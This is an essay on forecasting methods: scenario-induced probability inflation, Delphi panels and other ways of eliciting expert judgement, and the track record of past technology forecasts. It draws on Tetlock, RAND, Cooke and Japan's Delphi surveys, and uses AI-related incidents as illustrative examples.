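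Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that explaining how something could happen makes people more confident in it because they temporarily assume that it is true. They ask how well it accounts for what they know, then look for evidence and interpret it on that assumption, and so neglect the alternatives. In an experiment cited in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), people still had more confidence a week later in a theory they had been led to explain.

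Facilitators often set this task. For example, a workshop may begin with "It is 2035 and an AI system has caused a disaster. How did it happen?" This may help people name harms they would otherwise miss, which would raise coverage. But if Koehler is right, right after the exercise is a bad time to ask the same people how likely the disaster is.

### How the parts come to exceed the whole

Splitting an outcome into parts can also inflate the probability people give it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that an AI system will cause a serious incident at a hospital this year, and 75% that none will. The organiser then divides "incident" into five routes, at most one of which can happen first, and asks how likely each is to be the first. The forecaster thinks of a plausible story for every route and gives each 12%. The routes now add up to 60%, and adding the 75% for no incident gives 135%.

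None of the five answers looks unreasonable by itself, but a question about one route does not prompt the forecaster to consider how much probability is already assigned to the others.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported this pattern among experts. Over almost 20 years, he collected forecasts from political and economic experts, most of whom had doctorates and who averaged 12 years of experience. He placed them on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, to "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily, and found that foxes forecast better.

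Some of these experts also did scenario exercises, including one about whether Canada would break up over Quebec, which Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts first answered the simple question, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then gave them more detailed futures that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. Exactly one of these futures had to happen, so their probabilities should also have added up to 100%, but they added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes.

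LeCompte adds, in a chapter-by-chapter review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, that the inflation was greater for experts than for well-informed outsiders, greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and greater the more detail Tetlock supplied. Foxes take unfamiliar possibilities seriously and can find reasons for them, whereas hedgehogs dismiss possibilities that conflict with their big idea. The foxes' openness normally helps them, but it seems to have hurt them here by leading them to give each branch a substantial probability. Similarly, experts may have inflated their estimates more than outsiders because they know enough to fill in the details of almost any scenario.

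When Tetlock had the experts adjust their numbers to add up to 100%, the hedgehogs, whom the exercise should have helped, tended to return to their original estimates. The foxes moved towards the new scenarios, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and the Canadian case is a reason for caution, because Quebec's voters rejected separation in 1995 by about one percentage point. If the vote had gone slightly differently, the foxes' shift towards a break-up might have looked like foresight.

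The inflated sums are stronger evidence, because probabilities that add up to 209% can't be correct whatever happens. Similarly, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that the more effort professional observers of world politics put into imagining how history might have gone, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many scenarios. However, according to LeCompte, exercises in Tetlock's book that took experts back to the conditions of the time partly corrected their tendency to remember their forecasts as better than they were.

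### When the higher estimate is the better one

One group of students gave a 3.1% probability to a flood caused by an earthquake, and another gave 2.2% to any flood. No student contradicted themselves, and the conjunction rule shows that the two estimates conflict but not which is wrong. The students who read only about a flood may have overlooked the risk of an earthquake in California, making 2.2% too low. Similarly, the forecasters in Istanbul who read nothing about Poland may have overlooked the most likely route to a diplomatic break. If so, the detail gave the other groups useful information, and the right correction was to raise the lower estimates.

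Neglect of some possibilities must be part of the explanation. People who look at a diagram of possible faults tend not to notice when whole branches are missing, and a scenario can put such a branch back. But neglect cannot explain everything. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 115 students compared two statements about a randomly chosen man. The first was that he had had a heart attack, and the second was that he had had one and was over 55. Although both statements were on the page, 58% picked the second as more probable.

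Whether unpacking helps therefore depends on whether people's initial estimates were too high or too low. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's experts already gave too much probability to change and to rare events, so vivid scenarios of change made their estimates worse. A group that had never considered some failure of an AI system would start with too low an estimate, which a vivid scenario could improve. For failures without precedent, it is usually hard to know whether the initial estimate is too high or too low.

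A scenario can still set a lower limit on a probability estimate. Anyone who believes that one route to a disaster has a 3% chance must give the disaster at least a 3% chance, even if their earlier estimate was lower. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for setting such limits, stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to assess probability.

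### Remedies, and which of them anyone has tested

Tetlock found that making the probabilities add up to 100% restored consistency but not accuracy. In the hospital example, dividing every estimate by 1.35 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of an incident is now 44%, up from 25%, only because the organiser split one side of the question into five and left the other whole. The Good Judgment Project's scenario training included this rule, but the trial did not test it separately.

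Writing rival stories has better support. Hirt and Markman had participants explain either one hypothetical outcome or two before judging what would happen. In their first two experiments, explaining a second outcome removed the bias towards the first, even when the second was not its opposite. Explaining the second outcome apparently prompted people to think of still more possibilities on their own. The third experiment showed that the alternative has to seem plausible, so a far-fetched scenario that planners include for contrast probably does little good. These experiments measured bias towards the explained outcome, not accuracy. However, in an experiment on forecasting from scenarios, people who also saw an opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts and felt more confident in them.

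Considering alternatives helped Hirt and Markman's participants but confused Tetlock's foxes. One difference is that the participants made a single judgement on a scale covering all the outcomes, so moving towards one outcome meant moving away from another. Tetlock's experts could raise the probability of one branch without lowering any other. An organiser might do better by asking people to divide 100 points among all the branches at once, including one for "something else", though this would not solve the problem of uneven splitting.

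Estimating each step conditionally, as in the six-step story, at least makes the multiplication visible. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first judgement inflates the second. Asking explicitly for the conditional probability and then multiplying should avoid this confusion, but none of the experiments described here tested the procedure on scenarios. A sceptic can also use it to make almost any disaster look negligible, by splitting the story into enough steps and overlooking other routes to the same outcome. Tversky and Kahneman did test a simpler change of wording. When they asked how many people out of a group fit each description, instead of asking for a percentage, conjunction errors became much less common.

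Forecasters can also start from a base rate and adjust it only slightly for the scenario. The tournament's probability training taught this among other things and did somewhat better than the scenario training. Collins notes that simple rules that projected the recent past forwards beat Tetlock's experts. Starting from a base rate is probably the best protection where a record exists. For a kind of failure that no AI system has yet shown, a forecaster has to use the record of something similar, and the choice of what counts as similar can matter more than any of the errors above.

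Many scenario planners prefer to avoid the problem by attaching no probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) presents the arguments for and against having managers treat all their scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each. Taken literally, equal likelihood is itself a forecast, which with four scenarios gives each a 25% probability and any other future zero. A company that spends money on one danger and not another has also judged their probabilities at least roughly, even if nobody wrote them down.

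Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative‐Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, find little evidence that scenarios reduce bias in forecasts, but suggest that this may be because experimenters used abbreviated scenarios. Fuller scenarios might reduce bias, but they could also increase it, since more detail inflated probability estimates further in Tetlock's exercises. Goodwin and Wright also argue that scenarios make forecasts more acceptable by supplying a rationale, which is an advantage only if the forecast was already sound.

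Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining scenarios with explicit probability forecasts. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a version of this from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Planners first write the scenarios, then break them down into early signs that would show which one is coming true. Forecasters estimate the probability of each sign as a separate question with a checkable answer, and planners revise the scenarios as the answers come in. This should keep a persuasive story from distorting the individual estimates. The method is still exploratory, and no trial has shown that it improves accuracy. Forecasters who answer dozens of separate questions can also easily give inconsistent probabilities.

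## Does the Delphi method give more accurate answers than other ways of asking experts?

Once planners have turned a scenario into questions with checkable answers, they can average experts' private estimates, hold a meeting, open a betting market or run a Delphi panel. In experiments, Delphi panels have usually been slightly more accurate than simple averages and ordinary meetings, but they have no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Nearly all of this evidence concerns estimates of a single number, so it is relevant to how accurately a group judges a risk, but hardly relevant to whether anyone thinks of the risk in the first place.

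### From one round to the next

After the experts answer privately in the first round, the organiser sends them all the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Each expert can then keep or change their answer. Often the organiser also asks the people with the highest and lowest answers for their reasons and circulates an edited version in the next round. Some panels add a round for counterarguments. When the answers stop changing, the median of the last round becomes the panel's answer.

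Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, saw advantages beyond anonymity. He argued that controlled feedback, in which experts see only what the organiser passes on, removes "noise", meaning discussion that serves the speakers' interests instead of the problem. The panel's answer is also a statistic, so the panel can reach one without anyone having to give in. The method therefore depends heavily on the organiser. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a textbook chapter, says that a good facilitator can dramatically improve a panel's chances of success, so a bad one can presumably ruin them.

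In this invented example, an organiser asks five experts how many serious security incidents involving AI agents a country's hospitals will report next year. They answer 10, 35, 45, 60 and 150. The organiser reports a median of 45, with the middle half of the answers between 35 and 60. In round two, the expert who answered 10 moves up to 25, the one who answered 150 moves down to 80, and the other three keep their answers.

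| Panel's answer | Round one | Round two | Error if the truth is 40 | Error if the truth is 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 49 | Falls from 20 to 9 | Rises from 90 to 101 |
| Median | 45 | 45 | Stays at 5 | Stays at 105 |

If the truth turns out to be 40, the second round helped. But if the expert who said 150 works for an insurer, has seen unpublished claims and is right, the panel has talked its one informed member out of a correct answer. Either way, the median stays at 45 because, as Dalkey pointed out, a median moves only if somebody crosses it. An organiser who reports medians would therefore publish the same answer after both rounds. The gap between the highest and lowest answers would have shrunk from 140 to 55, although the experts had learned only what the others thought.

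### RAND's experiments on factual questions

Dalkey's team at RAND ran its main experiments in 1968 with paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They didn't know the answers but knew enough to guess, and their answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

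After the students saw the median and quartiles, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. None of the eleven groups got worse more often than it got better. This is decent evidence that the median tends to improve between rounds. However, Dalkey was not particularly impressed by the size of the improvement, and the students' answers moved towards each other much more than towards the truth.

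His comparison with face-to-face discussion is weaker evidence. Two groups of five graduate students each answered 20 questions, half by questionnaire and half by discussion, with the halves swapped between the groups. The questionnaire gave the better answer on 13 questions and discussion on seven. If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The discussions were also unusually disciplined, since each group had to list everything it knew and work out the answer in several ways before settling on one. Few real committees do this, so Delphi's margin over an ordinary meeting might have been larger.

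A study by Campbell, which Dalkey cites, came closer to real forecasting by asking graduate students, some with business experience, to predict 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that could talk freely and use any method they liked were more accurate on two. When Campbell then had the groups discuss some of the indices face to face, the Delphi groups' answers got worse in seven of nine cases. The other groups' answers improved in six of nine, perhaps because they had more room to improve.

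### Feedback or second thoughts?

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experimental evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of individual estimates in 12 studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

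This count leaves out the size of each win. But if every study were a coin toss, one side or the other would win at least 12 of 14 only about 1% of the time, so the advantage over plain averaging is probably real. The result against discussion groups is much less certain, because one side or the other would win at least five of six about 22% of the time. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) recounted the comparison with discussion groups. They dropped two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical estimates, which left three wins to one.

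Even Delphi's 12 wins to two over plain averages may not be due to feedback, because a Delphi group gets a second try and a plain average doesn't. In RAND's earlier almanac experiment, people who got no feedback did just as well on their second attempt as people who got it. The 1968 experiments suggested that feedback did help. Of two groups that answered again without feedback, one improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, and the other improved on four and got worse on seven. A comparison group with feedback improved on eight and got worse on five. Dalkey concluded that feedback caused the improvement, but with 20 questions per group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

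In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996), Rowe and Wright had groups forecast economic and political events under three conditions, which differed in whether people received feedback and what kind. They also tested whether people's confidence, self-rated expertise and desire for the event to happen were related to their accuracy and their willingness to change an answer. Accuracy rose in all three conditions, including the one without feedback. Some of Delphi's advantage over a plain average therefore probably comes from asking people twice, which an organiser can do without summarising their answers.

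Rowe and Wright thought that different processes had produced the similar gains, but that their results on the whole fitted the "theory of errors". In this theory, people who know more tend to keep their answers while people who know less move towards the middle, so the group's average shifts towards the better-informed members. In the hospital example, the three experts who held firm averaged about 47 and the whole panel 60. When the others moved towards those three, the mean became more accurate if the truth is 40, but less accurate if it is 150.

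Dalkey had found that students who kept their answers were more accurate in round one than students who changed them. However, those who kept their answers also tended to be closer to the median, so they may have held firm because the feedback gave them no reason to move, not because they knew more. He had better evidence that knowledge had some effect: among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers by more. He called this the "pull of the true", and it was much weaker than the pull of the median.

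It is less clear what kind of feedback makes a Delphi panel more accurate. Many organisers circulate panellists' reasons, and Bolger and Wright (2011) argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that detailed reasoning is the best available guide to the right answer. When Dalkey tested this with a control group, adding reasons improved accuracy no more than feeding back the median and quartiles alone. But his students had only opinions to exchange, and he noted that nobody had yet tried feeding back hard information. The insurer's unpublished claims would be hard information, and a panel that circulates only medians cannot use them.

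### Groups that talk or trade

In a nominal group, members write down private estimates, discuss them in person, and then write down private estimates again. The organiser combines the final estimates. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on the answer. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance should pay up to 70 cents for it, so the price serves as the group's estimate.

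Graefe and Armstrong compared both methods with Delphi and with ordinary meetings. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, and gave them an hour to answer ten questions. One question was what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given that the figure for 1900 was 4.1%. The last two columns of the table show the number of questions on which each method did significantly better or worse than meetings.

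| Method | What members could exchange | Average error, in percentage points | Better than meetings | Worse than meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous estimates and written comments | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal group | Open talk between two private estimates | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction market | Prices only | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meeting | Open talk | 7.21 | – | – |

The overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant, though Delphi was the only one that clearly beat an average of its members' first estimates. With only 11 groups per method, Graefe and Armstrong could easily have missed a worthwhile difference, so their result doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, calculated that an experiment comparing Delphi panels of two sizes would need 60 groups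 of each size for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect.

Earlier comparisons are also inconclusive. Graefe and Armstrong cite one from 1973 in which nominal groups were more accurate than Delphi groups, and two from the early 1980s that found no difference.

The markets may have done poorly partly because of how the experiment was set up. Each market had only about five traders, who were new to trading and could not explain why they bought or sold. In a field experiment described in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasting problems. But a market needs an outcome that settles the bets, and few traders would tie up their money for 20 years or bet on a catastrophe that might stop them from collecting.

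The students liked nominal groups best and markets least. Delphi groups trusted their answers the most, although they also reported the most disagreement, and people in meetings trusted theirs the least. This could matter for preparedness, since managers may ignore a forecast if the forecasters themselves don't believe it. But Graefe and Armstrong warn that satisfaction with a method is not evidence of its accuracy.

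The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to combine the privacy of Delphi with the conversation of a nominal group. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a version for managers of natural resources. Each expert privately gives a best estimate with an upper and a lower bound. The group then sees and discusses everyone's estimates, each expert privately revises their own, and the organiser averages the results. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for researchers who run trials on rare diseases, recommends leaving names off the estimates so that nobody defers to a senior colleague.

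*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, whose participants used IDEA to rank emerging issues, reports that the protocol did well against prediction markets in early studies. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that discussion adds anything to a Delphi panel with written comments. The best reason to include discussion is probably that it lets people find out they have read the question differently.

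### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, weights experts' answers by how well they do on test questions. His panels average about 11 members. For each question, every expert gives a median and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the truth. About 14 of the questions are tests from the experts' field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. An expert whose 90% ranges miss the truth on five of the 14 is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than 1% of the time. The organiser gives that expert little or no weight and gives more to experts whose ranges are both reliable and informative.

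*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that in 49 panels, combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights gave an average error of 3.8 times the true value. Weighting experts by how well they answered test questions cut this to 2.2 times. A few very large errors dominate averages like these, so they are a poor guide to how much a typical panel would gain from the weighting.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) found that weighting experts by performance improved by 65% on the common shortcut of combining only their medians. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved on it by 46%, so most of the gain came from using their stated uncertainty, which requires no test questions. Dalkey had seen a hint of this in 1968. When he asked 30 students for quartiles instead of a single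 number, the group median improved between rounds on ten questions and got worse on only one. This was the best result in his series, but he had no comparison group.

Some experts will do well on 14 test questions by luck. To guard against this, researchers can calculate the weights from some of the test questions and score the panel on the others. The magazine Resources reports that a check of this kind across 62 studies favoured performance weights. Cooke wrote in the same magazine that good forecasting is not correlated with citations or status, so reputation is a poor basis for recruiting a panel.

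This does not show that Cooke's method is more accurate than Delphi, because he compared it with equal weighting of experts, not with a second round of feedback. An organiser could use both, and some Delphi organisers do weight their panellists by measured performance. Finding test questions is harder. Volcanologists can be tested on past eruptions, but for a failure that no AI system has yet shown, the organiser would have to use questions about other failures and hope that skill carries over.

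### What agreement is worth

Critics of Delphi have long suspected that it produces agreement by making people conform, and Dalkey's own data partly support them. Answers converged between rounds more than the gain in accuracy justified, and for a given amount of disagreement, the group's answer was further from the truth in round two than in round one. Dalkey thought the answers had converged too much and planned to try weaker feedback, such as telling people only where they stood in the group and not the median.

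Agreement before any feedback may be more informative than agreement after it. In the RAND experiments, the group's error tended to be larger when the first-round answers varied more. Even on the questions students felt most competent to answer, the group's typical error was about 15% when their answers were close together and a factor of nearly five when they were far apart.

Cooke, however, examined 40 panels with a total of 698 experts and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Agreement about the likely range was associated with accuracy only when a panel's members were generally well calibrated, and otherwise with inaccuracy. Unlike Dalkey's students, scientists on the same panel have had similar training, read the same papers and often know each other, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. AI researchers are surely more like Cooke's scientists,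 and keeping their answers anonymous would not remove assumptions they shared before the panel began.

Defenders of Delphi reply that panellists conform too little. Bolger and Wright treat people's tendency to give too little weight to others' views as a bias. In a later study, Bolger and colleagues had 252 people answer ten yes-or-no questions about future events, then showed each person between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons. Two thirds of these answers always disagreed with the person's own, yet people changed at most just over one answer in ten. Changes for the worse roughly cancelled out changes for the better.

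That result is less damaging to Delphi than it looks. The experimenters made everyone face a majority that disagreed with them, even people who were right, so the majority's opinion contained no information about the truth, whereas on a real panel it usually contains some. Most people's first answers were also correct, so if people switched to right and wrong answers about equally often, those who started out wrong must have been more likely to switch. The experiment doesn't rule out conformity in practice. Bolger and colleagues note that opinions shift substantially in real Delphi surveys, where most questions have a scale on which people can move part of the way.

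In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe conclude that experts are most likely to change their opinions appropriately when the group is mixed and minority opinion has some protection. Organisers can provide some of that protection if they follow IDEA in not asking for consensus. They can also publish the first-round answers next to the final ones. In the hospital example, readers would then know that one expert had originally said 150, and could ask why.

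### Vague questions, dropouts and students

The expert who said 10 and the one who said 150 may have been answering different questions. If one counted only incidents that injured a patient and the other counted every leaked file, they could both be right, and the compromises of 25 and 80 would be wrong under either definition. Experts who exchange only numbers are unlikely to notice that their definitions differ. Written reasons and a trial run of the questions help, but if a panel settles on 45 "serious incidents" without defining the term, nobody can check the estimate.

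Dropout can also create agreement without anyone changing their mind. If the expert who said 150 leaves, the mean of the remaining four answers is 37.5, down from 60, and the panel looks much more united. People with unusual views may well be the most likely to leave. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, tested on a real panel whether the form of feedback affects dropout and agreement, and called the results "mixed messages" in their subtitle. Organisers can at least report how the people who left had answered, and recalculate the first-round median without them.

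The most serious objection to the evidence is that much of it comes from students guessing almanac facts. Dalkey found that his students did best with about 30 seconds per question and somewhat worse with one or two minutes, which would be poor guidance for experts assessing a new technology. He replied that early trials with real predictions had shown much the same pattern of convergence and accuracy, and Campbell's results on economic indices support him. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* also supports him. In that study, established work groups made real sales forecasts, and all four group techniques beat an average of the members' biased individual forecasts. The most successful techniques included Delphi's first round and adopting the forecast of the member whom the group judged most accurate.

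Rowe and Wright argue that laboratory studies may underestimate Delphi, because the version usually run with students differs so much from the original idea of a panel of experts who exchange considered views. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to do better when members know different things, and meetings to do worse when some members outrank others. The members of their own groups did not differ in knowledge or rank. Members of a panel on hospital incidents would probably differ in both, with an insurer, a software supplier and a government regulator each holding records that the others had never seen.

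## How well did past expert panels foresee new technologies and their hazards?

Most laboratory tests of Delphi used students and questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. But a few groups of working experts have forecast technologies decades ahead, and enough time has passed to check their forecasts. Roughly half to two thirds of the inventions on the best-studied lists have come about in some form, though the figure depends heavily on who judges the forecasts and how strictly. There is much less evidence on how well these groups foresaw hazards.

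### RAND's forecasts of 1964

The best-known early Delphi forecast is RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked for or advised RAND. Each panel went through four rounds, roughly two months apart, and made forecasts up to 50 years ahead.

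The science panel's members first listed inventions they thought both urgently needed and feasible. Gordon and Helmer merged the answers into 49 items and asked how likely each was to arrive in various periods. They used each expert's reply to work out the year by which that expert thought the item had an even chance of arriving, then took the group's median. The median fell between 1971 and 1975 for automatic translators and transplanted organs. It was 1986 for controlled fusion power and 1990 for limited control over regional weather.

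In a handbook chapter decades later, Gordon listed 13 of the study's forecasts as on target, including organ transplants, automated translation and oral contraceptives. The five big misses he listed were fusion, weather control, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, a manned landing on Mars, and a world population below 6 billion in 2000.

Gordon's score of 13 out of 18 is weaker evidence than it seems, because he called his own review cursory and the panels had dated well over a hundred items. He also ignored the predicted dates. He counted machine translation as a success although the machines of the 1970s were nowhere near good enough for general use, and he counted the contraceptive pill although American doctors had been prescribing it since 1960.

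The space panel predicted the date of the Moon landing to within about a year, which was one of the panels' best forecasts. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the specialists agreed closely about the near future in space, and attributed this to the firm timetable they were working to. The panel was largely reporting a plan that was already funded. Forecasts beyond that plan were much worse. The panels expected a permanent lunar base and manned flights past Mars and Venus by 1984.

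On another item, the automation panel's answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate. The panel estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third round the median was 1995, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2025. In the fourth it was 1990, with the middle half between 1984 and 2000. No machine could do this by 2000, so the narrower range was wrong, while the earlier range still allowed for dates up to 2025.

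### Marking a whole list

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored every item, rather than selected examples, on a list that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. The list contained 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by 2000. It came from a think tank, not a Delphi panel, but it is a useful comparison.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges rated each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower counted as accurate, and about 45% met that standard. The judges rated "Pervasive business use of computers" very well and months-long human hibernation very badly. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were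 correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than this. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, in which they meant only that each item had a good chance, but he thinks a second list in the same book counts against it. They gave the 25 "less likely" innovations on that list even odds, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities as high as 83%, so they must have considered the first 100 even more likely.

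The 45% figure depends partly on the marker's judgment. Andy Hines, who runs the foresight programme at the University of Houston, marked the same list and found that 49% of the items had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close, so a lenient marker could report 74%. Hines also mentions that he and his colleagues had scored about 67% on their own forecasts, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. These higher scores may reflect better forecasting, but they may also reflect leniency, since the forecasters marked their own work.

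Japan has by far the largest record. Its government has surveyed thousands of experts about every five years since 1971, using two Delphi rounds and a horizon of about 30 years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how twelve panels reviewed the first five surveys and marked each topic as fully, partly or not realised. About 70% were at least partly realised. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (2011), gives the split between these three categories about 20 years after each survey.

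| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 1992 survey's success rate is 68% if partly realised topics count and 10% otherwise. The panels seem to have judged partial success generously. For example, artificial intelligence that mimics the thought process in the brain, which the experts in 1992 expected in 2017, was rated as partly realised at the end of 2009. A later assessment by the same institute, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), added a search for published evidence to support such ratings. The rate of full realisation fell from 28% to 10%, possibly because the later surveys included more fundamental science.

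The assessors did not compare expected dates with real ones, because they often couldn't say in which year a technology had arrived. Their results therefore don't show how far off the forecasts were. In 1977 the experts expected that a way to prevent cancer from spreading would exist by 1993. In 1982 they expected it by about 2000, in 1992 by about 2010, and in the ninth survey, carried out in 2009, by 2023. Experts also often expected developments too late. Between 20 and 30% of the topics that they had expected to come about after the 20-year check had at least partly done so by then. Just before scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, a panel had expected the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. Yokoo blames the median, which drops the opinion of the few people who foresee a breakthrough.

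The Japanese panels also did comparatively well on computing and badly on energy and transport, much as Albright's judges found for Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Perhaps steady improvements in chips made computing easier to forecast, but the IQ machine forecast is a reason not to rely too much on that pattern.

### From inventions to hazards

Gordon and Helmer drew four warnings from their panels' answers: a major war, unequal distribution of food and other goods amid plenty, social upheaval from automation, and misuse of genetics to select people. By 2000, hunger amid plenty had continued, but there had been no third world war or mass unemployment from automation, and genetic selection had barely begun. These outcomes don't make the warnings mistaken, since the war panel had put the chance of a major war within 25 years at only about 20%.

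The omissions are more informative, since none of the four concerns the climate, a new epidemic or computer crime. These gaps are easy to pick out with hindsight, and a fair measure of coverage would need an independent list of the period's main hazards. But a list of four could not cover much, and Gordon and Helmer said plainly that their study could not uncover the unexpected.

Conservation scientists have a better record. A horizon scan is a search for early signs of issues that are not yet on the agenda. An international group has run one every year since 2009, using Delphi-like voting to choose the final issues. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) assessed how each of the 15 issues from the first scan had developed in scientific papers and the news. By their count, five had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not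 emerged.

Precision is therefore 73% (11 out of 15) if moderate effects count and 33% if they don't. Even the lower figure is respectable, because the organisers had looked for issues that were poorly known at the time, whereas many of Japan's topics were already under study. The list has also stayed short. BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* reports that the 2026 edition again has 15 issues.

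But the scan's leaders evaluated it themselves, and attention in journals and newspapers is only a rough measure of harm. Not all the issues were hazards, either. The reviewers single out three successes. Microplastic pollution is clearly a hazard, but synthetic meat and mobile sensors could help conservation as easily as hurt it. The reviewers also looked at whether 12 conservation organisations knew of the issues and had become involved in them. This is closer to measuring preparedness, though an organisation may have started work on microplastics because they were widely discussed rather than because of the scan.

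All these scores measure precision. *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* makes the same observation about technology Delphis, whose predictive value people usually measure by the share of forecasts that have since been implemented. The count of 5, 6, 1 and 3 cannot reveal an issue that nobody proposed. To measure the 2009 scan's coverage, a reviewer would have to list the issues that mattered most to conservation in 2019 without looking at the scan, and then check how many of them it contained.

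### Bombs and borders

A study of long-range political forecasts allows both measures, within limits. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, alongside his main research on expert judgement. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, but left out easy cases, such as whether Iceland would become a nuclear power.

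Two simple rules served as benchmarks for the forecasters. One always predicted no change, and the other always gave the real frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known beforehand. On nuclear weapons, specialists beat both rules by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. They also beat the non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better). On borders, both groups beat the frequency rule, but the specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 against the non-specialists' 0.092.

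Tetlock and colleagues also counted how often forecasters were right when they gave a probability above 50%. If we treat each of those answers as a warning, we can calculate precision and coverage from the study's figures.

| Forecasts | Precision: warnings that came true | Coverage: changes that forecasters had warned of |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 51 of 66 (77%) | 51 of 69 (74%) |
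| Nuclear weapons, others | 46 of 83 (55%) | 46 of 111 (41%) |
| Borders, specialists | 56 of 74 (76%) | 56 of 152 (37%) |
| Borders, others | 110 of 151 (73%) | 110 of 324 (34%) |

Specialists' warnings were equally precise on both subjects, but their coverage differed. Border specialists were usually right when they gave a warning, but they gave none for most of the changes.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the 69 are the same few events, counted once for each forecaster and period. There were four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. The forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all their answers were zero. More importantly for hazards, the researchers wrote the list of countries, so the forecasters never had to think of a candidate,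 and a bomb programme in an unlisted country would not have lowered anyone's coverage.

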